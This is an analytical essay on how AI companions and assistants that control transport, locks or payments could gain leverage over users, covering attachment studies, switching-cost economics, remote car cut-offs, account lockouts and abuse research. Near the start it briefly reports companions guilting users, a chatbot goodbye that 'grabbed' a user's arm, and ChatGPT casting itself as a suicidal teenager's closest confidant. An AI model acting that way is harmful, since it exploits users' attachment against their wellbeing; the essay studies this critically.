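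Guilt may matter more in longer relationships, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their AI companions often expressed needs and left them feeling responsible for the companion's wellbeing. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. A participant who has used a chatbot for 15 minutes is unlikely to feel this obligation.

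### The case that chat is the greater danger

Even if attachment to a chatbot is usually modest, chatbots might still pose a greater danger than assistants like Ana's. They are cheap, and nobody has to buy a car or fit a new lock to use one. They are available late at night, when friends are asleep, and as Shi and colleagues note, people can confide in them without fear of embarrassment or of burdening a friend. Because these conversations are private, family and friends may not notice when someone is becoming too attached.

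Far more people are exposed, too. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which about a quarter of users had used AI for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of the British adults in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were much more common for this than dedicated companion apps.

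A small effect on each person can add up to a large effect overall. Suppose ten million people would each pay $30 a month to keep a chatbot, while 100,000 people would each pay $280 a month to keep an assistant like Ana's. The leverage over the chatbot users would total $300 million a month, compared with $28 million over the assistant users. Besides raising its price, a company with that many users could, for instance, try to influence how they vote.

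Severe harm can also occur when an AI has no control over transport, home access or money. Shi and colleagues describe the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family testified to the US Senate that the chatbot had gradually presented itself as his closest confidant.

This is a strong case for regulators to pay attention to chatbots first. But it is based on how many people are affected, not how strong the hold on each person is, so it leaves open whether the same friendliness would give a company more leverage over Ana than over her neighbour. A company that added door locks and payments to a popular chatbot would also add the risks of access control to those of chat.

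### When the user has to come back

Nobody in these trials needed the chatbot to get home or pay a bill. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by people's use of the chatbot's advice, which does not show how badly off they would be without it. The trials therefore bear on only one part of leverage, the pain of losing the relationship. They also do not test the effect of giving an AI a body, which other researchers have studied by comparing robots with chatbots.

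The trials also measure that pain mostly in points on a scale, which do not show what a person would put up with. In their preliminary test, Kirk and colleagues asked what people would pay for a month's access, from nothing to £30, but they asked after single conversations, before much attachment could have formed. During the four weeks, they also invited participants to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity and discussed with them whether they were willing to continue with the study. They have reserved those results for a separate paper. The results would come closer to Emerson's test of power because they concern how people respond to a request.

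The payments in the trials gave people a reason to keep talking to a chatbot that they found less and less engaging, and during that time their separation distress grew. Ana's need for a car could have a similar effect. Her neighbour can stop using her assistant when it bores her, as most of the Replika users did once their payments ended, but Ana has to use hers whenever she goes out. If attachment grows with repeated contact even as enjoyment fades, access control could increase it by keeping her in contact with the assistant. She might equally come to resent an assistant she can't avoid, and none of these trials can show which is more likely.

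The experiments on goodbyes have a similar limit. A participant who read that the chatbot had grabbed her arm could click a button and leave, and some people replied with jokes or insults. If an assistant that controlled her car's locks sent the same message while she was inside, she would have reason to take it as a threat.

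## What a physical body adds to attachment

Suppose Ana's neighbour moves her assistant from her phone into a small robot on her kitchen table. It runs on the same model and still controls nothing she needs, so if she grows fonder of it, the body is the likely cause. Several experiments have compared robots with chatbots or on-screen characters in this way, but most lasted less than a day and few measured attachment.

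### Two weeks with a crocheted robot

In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave 26 university students two weeks of daily cognitive behavioural therapy exercises to do at home. This therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen students worked with a robot and 12 with a chatbot, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model produced the words for both.

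The robot, called Blossom, had a grey crocheted cover. It turned its head from side to side while reading the model's messages aloud. While it waited for an answer, its head rose and fell as if it were breathing. Both groups used the same web application.

Four trained annotators then labelled the students' replies. They separated disclosures of fact from disclosures of opinions, judgements and emotions, which psychologists call evaluative intimacy. Mentioning a father's illness would be factual, for example, while admitting to resenting him for it would be evaluative. From the first day to the last, the share of replies high in evaluative intimacy rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot.

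The gap between the groups grew from 7 to 30 percentage points, a change that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). The share of replies showing active engagement also rose with the robot, from 84% to 90%, and fell with the chatbot, from 79% to 69%. The robot did not significantly change how much students disclosed about the facts of their lives.

These results are striking for such a cheap and simple body, but the sample was tiny. In groups of 12 and 14, two or three unusually open students can shift an average a lot, which makes the averages fragile. On the first day, the average share was higher with the robot, but the median share was higher with the chatbot (26% versus 22%). The exercises were also optional after the eighth day, and the analysis compared only the first and last days.

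Blossom also spoke, while the chatbot used text, so the voice could explain some of the difference. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice on emotional dependence in their ChatGPT trial, but dependence is a different outcome from disclosure. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and students might not tire so quickly of a current chatbot. Kian and colleagues excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on a standard depression questionnaire, so we can learn little from the study about people in greater distress, who might rely on a robot more.

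Disclosure is also a poor measure of attachment. A patient can tell a doctor something very private and have no wish to see the doctor again. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) argue that neither disclosure nor engagement is enough to show that someone is attached to a robot. They would also want evidence that the tie outlasts the novelty, and that the person seeks the robot out, is distressed when it is really gone, and prefers it to an identical robot. The person should also turn to it for comfort when frightened or tired, and feel secure enough to explore because it is there. Kian and colleagues tested none of this. Their results suggest that a body can keep people talking openly, but not that the students became attached to Blossom.

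### Earlier robots, on screen and in the room

Researchers compared robots with animated characters long before either could hold an open-ended conversation. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 such experiments. The physical robot did better outright in 63.1% of them and did better with mixed results in another 15.4%. The alternative did better in 6.1%, and there was no difference in the rest.

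This count gives a slight advantage for the robot the same weight as a large one. Most of the experiments were short and typically measured what people thought of the robot or how well they did a task with it. One experiment in the review, by Segura and colleagues, came closer to measuring whether people wanted to return to the robot. When participants could choose, they had more of their interactions with a physical robot than with a virtual version of it, although their ratings did not reflect this preference.

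A robot on a table differs from a chatbot in that it has a body and is in the room with the person. To separate the effects of these two differences, Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments, some of which showed people a robot on video. People responded more positively to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen, but they responded in much the same way to a robot and an animated character when both were on screens. Adding a picture of a robot to a chatbot on a phone would therefore probably make little difference.

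An older experiment's results on disclosure point the opposite way from those of Kian and colleagues. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, had 113 people discuss their health and habits with a robot nurse or an animated copy of it. Everyone typed their answers, including those to embarrassing questions such as whether they had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

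| Version | Words disclosed about own bad behaviour | Minutes spent | Sense of presence (rating) | Lifelikeness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animated copy on a monitor | 28.6 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Animated copy, life-size on a large screen | 22.6 | 13.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Robot in another room, on live video | 16.3 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Robot in the same room | 15.7 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

People rated the robot in the room as the most trustworthy and sociable of the four, but they told it the least about their bad behaviour. Powers and colleagues attribute this to fear of being judged, which is stronger in front of others than at a computer. However, people disclosed almost as little to the robot on live video, so its presence in the room cannot fully explain this.

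The two studies may be compatible. The robot nurse asked strangers awkward questions for about 15 minutes, whereas Blossom spent two weeks in students' homes, which may have been long enough for embarrassment to fade. If so, a body would make people more guarded at first and more open later. Nobody has tested this by following the same people from a first meeting onwards.

### A null result with a newer model

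*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removed one weakness of the Blossom study by giving the chatbot a voice as well. Sixty people talked to either the chatbot or Pepper, a humanoid robot, both running on GPT-4o. Half of each group heard an empathetic tone and half a neutral one. They discussed Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles, and then said how many hours they would volunteer to help her.

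People who had talked to the robot offered about 3.7 hours on average, compared with about 3.8 for people who had talked to the chatbot. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how likeable or trustworthy they found the robot or chatbot, or in how much they felt they were with a social being.

This should only somewhat lower confidence that a body reliably makes an AI more appealing. Each combination of body and tone had just 15 people, and the reported test statistics correspond to a sample of 30, half the number who took part. The conversation was also brief, and sympathy for Katie is different from fondness for Pepper. Darwesh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Seo and colleagues in which people seemed to feel more empathy for a physical robot than for a simulated one.

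### Bodies for companions people already love

People who are already close to an AI might react more strongly if it gained a body. *If I Can See You* (Chen, Zhan and Jin, 2026) explored this with 17 users, 12 of whom described their AI companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, the users kept a diary of moments when they might want the companion there. The researchers then edited the companion into photos of those scenes to show how it might look through mixed-reality glasses, which overlay virtual objects on the real world.

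Most participants expected a visible companion to feel more real, and several thought they would tell it more. One said that switching to another AI might then feel "a bit like cheating". Another also expected to become exclusive, but said he would happily ask a different AI for advice on a thesis. If other people made the same distinction, a deeper attachment to one AI would not stop them from getting practical services, such as taxi bookings, elsewhere.

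Participants also saw drawbacks to a body. They did not want the companion visible in the bathroom or while they were driving, and some said a voice alone left more to the imagination. They were guessing about a product that nobody had built, so their answers are better evidence of what users hope for and fear than of how attached they would become.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built Deco, a phone app that turns an object its owner already cherishes, often a plush toy, into an AI character. In a laboratory comparison, 25 people reported a stronger emotional bond with Deco than with a personalised companion that had no physical counterpart. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a body, because people already loved the object and the two companions differed in other ways.

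Still, Deco suggests how a body could make a companion harder to replace. Jiang and colleagues interviewed nine toy owners before designing the app, and five were attached to their particular toy and its history. A company can't copy a toy that has travelled with its owner for four years the way it can copy years of conversation to a new phone.

Khan and Blagrove report that after Sony withdrew support for its robot dog AIBO in 2014, some owners paid other firms to keep their dogs running instead of buying newer models. Bomb-disposal operators have likewise turned down identical replacements and asked for their own robot to be repaired. These choices come closer to showing leverage than any rating scale does, because people gave something up to keep a particular machine. But these are uncontrolled observations, and Khan and Blagrove note that people also grieve when a companion app shuts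 down, so intense attachment doesn't require a body.

### Why a body might deepen attachment

Social presence, the feeling of being with someone, is the explanation researchers have tested most. Powers and colleagues found that people felt more of it with a robot in the room, while Darwesh and colleagues found no significant difference. Neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether stronger social presence leads to more distress when the robot goes away.

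A robot also stays in sight when nobody is using it. Schmidmaier and Mayer (2026) argue in *Embodiment as Sociomaterial Factor in Empathic Agents* that this can turn occasional conversations into a constant presence. They suggest that as the robot becomes part of daily routines, people could take their frustrations to it before they turn to friends. This is plausible, but they offer no data. A trial could test it by having half the owners put the robot in a cupboard between conversations. Keeping the robot in sight could also weaken attachment, since people may stop noticing something that is always there. Khan and Blagrove cite long-term studies in which interest in robots tended to decline after a few weeks.

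Evidence on shared routines is indirect. Mitchell and Jeon, in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, reviewed 30 studies of attachment to robots, 12 of which linked attachment to time spent together. But time together need not involve a routine, and 16 of the 30 studies lasted a day or less. In one, by Kim and colleagues, 60 adults reported more attachment to a robot that acted as their caregiver than to one they cared for themselves. This may mean that people become attached to robots that are useful to them, but the study involved a single laboratory session, whereas Ana's car brings her home every night.

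Touch is hard to study separately from everything else a robot does. Khan and Blagrove describe a care home where residents' stress hormones improved after two robotic seals arrived, but there was no control group. A later trial compared the same kind of seal with one whose robotic features were switched off. Residents could stroke either one, so the comparison tested the seal's responses more than its fur. The trial also measured outcomes such as mood and agitation, not attachment.

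Touch would matter little for Ana, whose assistant's body is a car. A humanlike shape may not matter much either. Mitchell and Jeon report an experiment by Davis and colleagues in which 86 adults met either a small humanoid robot or one resembling a vacuum cleaner. The robot's shape had no direct effect on their affection for it.

### A body is not a power to refuse

The neighbour might miss her table robot badly if its maker shut it down, but she could still leave the house, get back in and pay for her shopping. The maker's only leverage over her would be the pain of losing a companion.

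A payment account has no body, but whoever controls it can stop Ana from buying food. A smart lock has a motor and so acts on the physical world in a small way, but it could shut her out just as effectively if she had never thought about it. In both cases the leverage comes from the practical loss, and it depends on whether she has another card or a spare key.

The car's power over Ana comes from its control of her journey, though it is easy to attribute that power to the car's body because the car has both. The deployer could strand her by refusing a booking, and a firm with human drivers could do the same.

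Ana's attachment to the assistant is also hard to measure because she relies on the car to get home. Khan and Blagrove don't treat continued use as a sign that someone seeks a robot's company if they also depend on it for something else, and they warn that distress at losing a robot can look the same as irritation at a broken tool. Ana uses her car whether or not she enjoys the conversation, and she would be upset if it failed to arrive. Researchers would have to give her another way home before they could tell how much she missed the assistant.

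## Control over access: lock-in and hold-up

The company that sends Ana's car and opens her door can make her dependent on it even if its assistant never chats. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since the 1980s. Their models start from switching costs. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace these costs to an investment that a customer would have to repeat with a new supplier.

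Switching costs can come from equipment, such as a lock that works with only one company's system, or from the time it takes to learn a product. People who have learned to use two assistants can move between them freely, but they have to return rented equipment and rent again each time they change supplier. Companies can also create switching costs by contract, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes.

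Some switching costs are psychological, because people come to prefer what they have already chosen. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which households behaved as though changing brands cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any brand. Switching cereals poses no practical difficulty, so even a product that doesn't talk to its customers can hold them through preference alone. But studies of this kind generally assume that shoppers ignore how today's choice will affect later ones, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

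### A bargain first, a higher price later

The basic model has two identical companies, one customer and two years. The companies cannot promise in the first year what they will charge in the second. If *s* is the customer's switching cost, competition leads to these prices:

first-year price = cost of serving her − *s*

second-year price = cost of serving her + *s*

Suppose each company spends $1,000 a year on serving Ana, and switching would cost her $600. In the second year her supplier can charge just under $1,600, because its rival would serve her for $1,000 but she would also have to spend $600 on moving. Both companies expect whoever wins her to make that extra $600, so they bid the first-year price down to $400. Ana pays about $2,000 over the two years, the same as she would have paid if switching were free.

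This is the best argument that lock-in is harmless, and in the model it holds even if Ana never thinks about the second year, because the companies plan for it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls the pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and doubts that the early bargain usually makes up for the later high prices. In most models, switching costs raise companies' profits. Each company concentrates on its existing customers and competes less hard for its rivals' customers, while buyers who expect a later price rise are less attracted by a discount today. Companies may also spend their expected profits on advertising, which doesn't lower Ana's bill. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments suggest that switching costs raise profits.

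A company that must charge everyone the same price has to be more careful about raising it, because an increase aimed at Ana would also put off new customers. This protects Ana less once the company has many locked-in customers and few new ones to win. It doesn't protect her at all if the company can negotiate a price with each person, which an assistant could easily do because it already talks to every customer separately.

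A price guarantee may not protect Ana either. Farrell and Klemperer point out that companies can exploit locked-in customers through poor quality as well as high prices, so a company that had frozen her subscription price could still send older cars or make her wait longer. A contract that fixes the price but not the quality is sometimes worse for the customer than no contract, because the company then exploits her in a more wasteful way.

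### From many suppliers to one

Hold-up means worsening the terms for someone who has made a commitment and can no longer leave without a significant loss. In his 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, Williamson (2018) traces it to investments that lose value when used elsewhere. Some of these exist from the start, while others build up during the contract, for example as people learn on the job. Many suppliers may compete for the original contract, but the buyer effectively has very few to choose from when it comes up for renewal.

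The contract can't prevent this, because nobody can foresee everything it would have to cover. Williamson expects most people to keep their word most of the time, but he worries about what happens when something unforeseen comes up and a lot is at stake. If a new city charge doubled the cost of running Ana's car, for instance, she and the company would have to settle who pays, and by then she could not easily switch to another company.

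Williamson was mainly describing companies that buy from other companies. Both sides are often locked into the relationship, so each has a reason to treat the other fairly. They can also sign long contracts backed by credible commitments, or merge. Ana can't buy her supplier, and a supplier with a million customers has invested very little in her.

Her position could worsen gradually. Suppose two taxi firms serve her street when she signs up, and she gives the assistant only a payment card and a few regular destinations. In the second year she fits a compatible lock and camera, and one taxi firm closes. By the third year the assistant stores the timetable of her hospital visits and the door codes for her carers, more of her devices work only through it, and the remaining taxi firm has stopped running at night. The figures below are invented and end at $250 a month, the amount the earlier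 sum gave for her practical ties.

| Year | Re-teaching her routines | Replacing linked devices | Switching cost per month, spread over a year | Monthly loss from using the best alternative | Largest monthly price rise she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $60 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 2 | $160 | $200 | $30 | $100 | $130 |
| 3 | $240 | $360 | $50 | $200 | $250 |

Each figure in the last column is measured from her original price and assumes the rise lasts twelve months, so if the company had already added $130 in the second year, it could add only another $120 in the third. The limit also depends on how far ahead she looks. If she spread the third-year switching cost of $600 over two years, it would come to $25 a month, and she would leave over any rise above $225.

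The limit grows by $200, of which $160 comes from worse alternatives and $40 from switching costs. A tool that moved all her routines to a new assistant for free would therefore help her less than a taxi firm that ran at night. With other numbers, switching costs could be the larger part, so a deployer would need to know which was larger before trying to reduce her dependence.

In this example, an early discount would have to be large to offset the later price increase. If the company charged the full increase in the second and third years, it would collect an extra $4,560. If the normal subscription is $150 a month, a free first year would return only $1,800 of that. To return the rest, the company would have to pay people to sign up, and Farrell and Klemperer note that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends.

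Ana could protect herself by using more than one supplier, because a customer who already knows how to use a second product can threaten to switch to it. Large buyers can go further, as American federal agencies did in the late 1970s when they used their purchasing strategies to push computer makers to make their systems compatible with rivals' systems. A company may even license a competitor so that buyers know they can switch later and feel safe signing up.

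A single household has less power. Ana's occasional trips would not keep a taxi firm in business, and each extra supplier means another account and another bill. Farrell and Klemperer call this extra trouble a shopping cost, and it puts a newcomer at a disadvantage if it sells only one of the things a customer wants. A firm offering Ana only rides would have to persuade her to split up services that now work together. A second supplier also helps little if it fails at the same time as the first. If Ana signed in to two ride apps through the same account, losing that account would lock her out of both.

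### A car that would not start

Lenders were remotely disabling borrowers' cars long before cars had conversational AI. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018) describes the case of Erin Hayes, who had bought a used car on credit near Raleigh, North Carolina. In 2013, after she had forgotten a payment, she got into the car at work and it beeped and would not start, because her lender had fitted a remote cut-off without her knowledge. She was 20 minutes from home. When she told the lender that she would try to pay, it switched the car back on for an hour.

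Such devices were common by then. KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* (2014) cites a New York Times figure of about two million vehicles. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sued USASF Servicing over the devices. USASF collected payments on loans from a chain of used-car dealers in the south-eastern United States. The CFPB said at the time that many car lenders require the devices.

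*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, describes how the system worked. After a missed payment, the car beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off. On the fifth day, USASF disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay. But USASF admitted that, because of programming and human errors, it had wrongly disabled vehicles at least 7,500 times. In at least 5,200 of those cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. The company also disabled vehicles at least 1,500 times after telling borrowers it would not.

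The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia had to put a dollar value on losing the use of a car in this way. It first rejected the regulator's figure of $500 for each wrongful cut-off because the regulator's own lawyers had supplied it. In November 2024 it accepted the same figure from an expert on car finance, who called it conservative, along with $100 for each day of false warning beeps. The $500 is twice the monthly price rise that Ana would accept in her third year. The comparison is rough, since the court was estimating harm and not what borrowers would have paid to avoid it. USASF had also gone bankrupt and never contested the case.

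Lenders have a serious defence of the device itself. Auto Dealer Today, a trade magazine, argues that a borrower in default could otherwise lose the car altogether, whereas a disabled car can be restarted with a phone call. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, the device also lets some people with poor credit get a car loan that a lender might otherwise refuse. So a company may give someone access because it can later cut it off. But this defence doesn't cover borrowers who were up to date with their payments. The court thought that any saving in loan costs from USASF's practices was tiny compared with the instability they caused.

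Both cases show how weak a person's position is once the car has stopped. Hayes needed to get home, so a lender that wanted to add a fee would have had strong leverage at that moment. Neither case is hold-up in the strict sense, though, because Hayes's lender asked only for money she owed and USASF gained no better terms from its errors.

These cases also show the limits of reputation as a protection for customers. A company that wants new customers has a reason to treat existing ones well if the new ones can find out how it behaves. Farrell and Klemperer think a company could plausibly build a reputation for charging old and new customers the same, because that is easy to understand and check. But Hayes could not have compared lenders on a device she didn't know about, and the court found that USASF's borrowers had no reason to expect wrongful cut-offs. A failing company also has less reason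 to protect its reputation. CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* puts the final judgment at $32.6 million for consumers plus a $10 million penalty, but by then the company had stopped operating, and the regulator had to claim the money alongside the company's other creditors.

### Losing an account

A dispute over one service can cut a customer off from another, as a 2023 case at Amazon showed. On 24 May a driver delivered a parcel to the home of Brandon Jackson, an American customer. The next day Jackson found that his Echo Show, an Amazon smart display, had signed out and that he could not use it to control his home. An Amazon executive told him that the driver had reported hearing racist remarks from Jackson's doorbell.

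Tsai's *Amazon Account Locked Due to Alleged Remarks to Driver* (2023) quotes Jackson's explanation that nobody was home and the doorbell had played an automatic message, "Excuse me, can I help you?" He says the driver, who was walking away with headphones on, must have misheard it. Fox Business' *Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices* reports that the lockout lasted until 31 May. Amazon told Fox Business it had investigated and found that Jackson did nothing inappropriate.

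Amazon had a legitimate interest in protecting its driver, and could have done so by pausing deliveries. But Jackson's deliveries and voice controls depended on the same account, so suspending it cut off both. Jackson asked why Amazon had to make his entire smart home unusable while it investigated. If Ana's car service and front door depended on a single account, another passenger's complaint about her behaviour in the car could also stop her door from opening.

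Although Jackson described an unusable home, he also said that he had not been completely "in the dark", because his devices ran locally. Stahie (2023), in *Amazon Suspends Account and Support for a Customer's IoT Devices*, explains that many of them worked through a control panel hosted in the house, so the effect was not substantial. Another company's voice assistant could presumably have handled the spoken commands, if it was compatible with the devices. Amazon's decision would have been much more serious for someone without such a fallback, and Stahie notes that many people rely entirely on the maker's servers. Like Jackson, Ana would have to set up an alternative before she needed it, and the effort would look wasted in the years when nothing went wrong.

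Users can also lose an account without being accused of anything specific. In *Randomly locked out of your Samsung account?*, Rao (September 2026) reported complaints from several users that Samsung had deactivated their accounts for unspecified security reasons. The account is optional, but it synchronises users' data across their phones and other devices. Some users recovered their accounts through customer support, while others could not reach anyone who could help. One user suspected that an alternative form of email address was the cause, but Samsung had not confirmed this or published a statement when Rao wrote.

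These reports come from online forums and do not show how many people lost access, and nothing suggests that Samsung was trying to get something from the users. But a customer who doesn't know why she has lost her account can't fix the problem or bargain over it, and she may have had no chance to copy her data first. The calculation of Ana's switching costs assumed that she could plan her departure. Those costs would be higher if the company ended the service overnight.

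### When owners love the machine

A price rise affects a customer differently when she is also fond of what she might lose. Kate Darling, who researches robot ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discusses the newer version of Sony's robot dog Aibo in an extract from her book *The New Breed* (2021) on Literary Hub. The dog cost $2,899.99 and needed a subscription to Sony's servers, which handled some of its computing and memory. The subscription was free for the first three years, and Sony had not yet announced the price after that.

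Darling thinks the arrangement makes commercial sense because the owners who keep using the dog pay for the servers. But she asks whether the later price would reflect the cost of those servers or what a household would pay to keep its companion "alive". The free period resembles the early bargain in the economists' model, and Sony could set the later price once owners had grown attached. An owner who loves one particular dog may not accept a rival's dog as a replacement, so competition from other robots would do little to hold the price down.

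Darling's argument is about what Sony could do, and she gives no evidence that it overcharged anyone. Owners of the earlier Aibo paid other firms for repairs, which suggests that her concern is realistic. It also suggests a remedy, since independent repairers let those owners keep the same dog without relying on Sony. An independent repairer would be much less useful for a dog whose memory is partly on Sony's servers.

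Embodied sold the robot Moxie as a companion to support children's social and emotional development. Embodied's *Moxie Subscription Plan* told parents that their fee covered the cost of running the robot's servers. In late 2024, an investor withdrew and the company announced that it was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* warned that Moxie would not work without the servers, which would probably shut down within days. The company could not offer refunds, though it would try to prioritise recent buyers if someone bought the business. Parents who had borrowed to buy the robot had to discuss the remaining payments with their lender. The terms of service had allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice.

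Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain it. Embodied could not use this distress to raise its prices and stay open, but a buyer of the company could have tried.

Owners could still keep their robots working, but it took some effort. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reports that Embodied planned a program called OpenMoxie, which would run on a home computer and replace the company's servers for basic functions. In the letter *Embodied's OpenMoxie Release*, the company told owners to update the robot before the servers closed for good by 30 January. Robots-Blog's *OpenMoxie Release* adds that the program came with no technical support and that owners took full responsibility for running it.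 A family without a suitable computer, some technical confidence and someone who saw the letter in time could lose the robot, however attached they were to it.

Common standards could make such rescues routine, and they can also lower prices. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of American toll-free numbers, which found that the largest phone company cut its prices substantially once businesses could keep their numbers when they switched companies. But suppliers often resist compatibility. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit.

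Compatibility can sometimes raise the price customers pay. Suppose only two companies offer the services Ana needs. It costs the first company $50 to provide her car service and $30 to provide her door service, while it costs the second $70 and $10. If she has to buy both services from one company, each can supply the pair for $80, and competition pushes the price down to that. If a common standard lets her combine services from both companies, she buys the car service from the first, which can charge just under its rival's cost of $70, and the door service from the second, which can charge just under $30. She pays nearly $100 in total. Compatibility is more likely to benefit her when more companies offer each service.

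For a child attached to a robot, the details of the standard matter even more than the price. A rule that let parents move their data to a different make of robot might not help much. Marion Kern, quoted in heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, warns that autistic children in particular can find any break in habit extremely stressful, and that swapping Moxie for another robot would not work. A standard that let another company run the same robot would give these families an alternative they could use.

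## People who hold both affection and control over another: abuse research and the law

People abused by a partner often love that partner and also depend on them for money, transport or a home. Researchers have spent decades studying why people in this position stay or go back, and their work is the closest human evidence on whether affection and practical control strengthen each other. Courts have dealt with related cases in which carers befriended the people they looked after and then received large gifts from them.

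The comparison is useful because few other cases combine affection with control. Most friendly suppliers, such as a talkative hairdresser, control nothing their customers badly need. The comparison does not imply that a company selling car rides behaves like an abuser.

### Control of money, transport and the home

Coercive control is a pattern of domination in which one person in a relationship restricts the other's resources, movement and contacts. The sociologist Evan Stark popularized the term in a 2007 book. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to women's accounts of such abuse, describes it as sustained surveillance, isolation and rule-setting. For example, a man who hides the car keys every weekday until his wife loses her job is exercising coercive control, though taking them once during an argument would be bad behavior without the sustained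 pattern.

In 2018 the Institute for Women's Policy Research in the United States surveyed 164 survivors of abuse. Some said their partners had hidden the car keys or their bus passes, flattened the tyres or used up the petrol. Others said their partners decided where they could go and who they could speak to.

Economic abuse is the part of this pattern that concerns money. The psychologist Adrienne Adams, interviewed in DeJong and Adams' *What you might not know about domestic violence and money*, defines it as behaviour that controls a partner's ability to get, use or keep economic resources. An abuser might dictate what his partner spends, stop her from working or take out loans in her name. In a study of women who had divorced abusive husbands, the median debt of this kind was $22,000.

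Economic abuse therefore makes a person's alternatives worse and leaving more expensive. Affection can create the opportunity for this abuse by leading the victim to trust the abuser. One woman told IWPR that her former partner ran up large debts on her credit cards after convincing her that he would pay them. She said it took her nearly seven years to find work and repair her credit.

Isolation affects both kinds of dependence at once. Adams points out that when abusers cut their partners off from friends and family, the partners lose both emotional and financial help. Suppose Ana's sister gives her lifts and keeps her company. If the sister stopped visiting, Ana would have worse alternatives to both the car service and the evening conversations. Two parts of her leverage sum would rise, though this alone would not make the total larger than the sum of its parts.

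### Why people stay or go back

Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, applied the investment model to intake interviews at a shelter for abused women. The model treats commitment as the sum of satisfaction, investments and lack of alternatives. Women were more committed if they had poorer economic alternatives, had invested more in the relationship, for instance by marrying, or had suffered less severe abuse. More committed women were more likely to go straight back to their partners on leaving the shelter. According to a later summary by Rhatigan, commitment also predicted whether women had stayed with or left their partners three months, six months and a year later.

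Rhatigan and Axsom (2006), in *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, repeated the analysis with 51 women from support organisations in North Carolina. Satisfaction, alternatives and investments each contributed separately to commitment, and satisfaction contributed the most. Satisfaction varied even among these women, who had sought help for abuse, because some still had good things to say about their partners. The result does not prove that feelings hold people more firmly than money does. Satisfaction and commitment are both feelings about the relationship, and the women reported them in the same questionnaires, so one would expect them to move together.

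Strube and Barbour, who had examined economic dependence and psychological commitment in a 1983 study, followed 251 abused women for *Factors Related to the Decision to Leave an Abusive Relationship* (1984). Those who had left by the follow-up were more likely to have a job and to have been in the relationship for a shorter time. Women who had said at the start that they were living with their partner because they loved him, faced economic hardship or had nowhere else to go were likely to still be with him.

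Strube and Barbour found that love and economic hardship were among eight factors that each helped to predict whether women left, even after accounting for the others. This is the most useful result in this group of studies for Ana's case because it covers both an emotional tie and a practical one. Strube's 1988 review, *Decision To Leave an Abusive Relationship*, similarly concludes from the wider evidence that women who stay often lack the means to leave and are also very committed to making the relationship last.

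The IWPR survey gives the most detail on practical ties. Of its respondents, 73% said they had stayed longer with an abusive partner or gone back to one because of money problems, and half of these had spent at least two more years with him. When shown a list of possible financial reasons, 83% of respondents chose being unable to support themselves or their children, or having nowhere else to live. About half chose the lack of affordable transport, and about half chose the cost of childcare. Sixteen percent stayed or went back because of health insurance.

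These percentages describe survivors IWPR reached through shelters and other programmes, not survivors in general. Someone who could afford a deposit on a flat might never have contacted one. Adams's own study with the National Domestic Violence Hotline also found that 73% stayed longer because of worries about money, but people who call a hotline are looking for help too. The IWPR list also contained only financial reasons, so respondents couldn't say they had stayed out of love. The survey shows that practical need can keep people in a relationship they want to leave, but not how need compares with affection.

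### Separate effects or reinforcement

A study can show that love and financial need each make a woman more likely to return to an abusive partner without showing that they reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of women who neither love their partner nor need his money return, compared with 40% of those who only love him and 45% of those who only need his money. Love then adds 20 percentage points and need adds 25. If the two effects add up, 65% of women who both love him and need his money should return. If 80% return, the extra 15 points come from love and need reinforcing each other.

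The main results of Strube and Barbour, and of Rusbult and Martz, concern separate effects. Knowing that love predicts staying when hardship is held constant is like knowing the 20 and the 25 in this example but not whether the last figure is 65 or 80. To find the last figure, researchers would have to compare all four groups, and even 251 women might be too few once divided that way.

Shelter studies may also miss the most informative cases, because every woman in a shelter has already left her partner for at least a night. If strong affection and severe practical need together keep some women from ever reaching a shelter, the sample will leave out the women in whom reinforcement is greatest.

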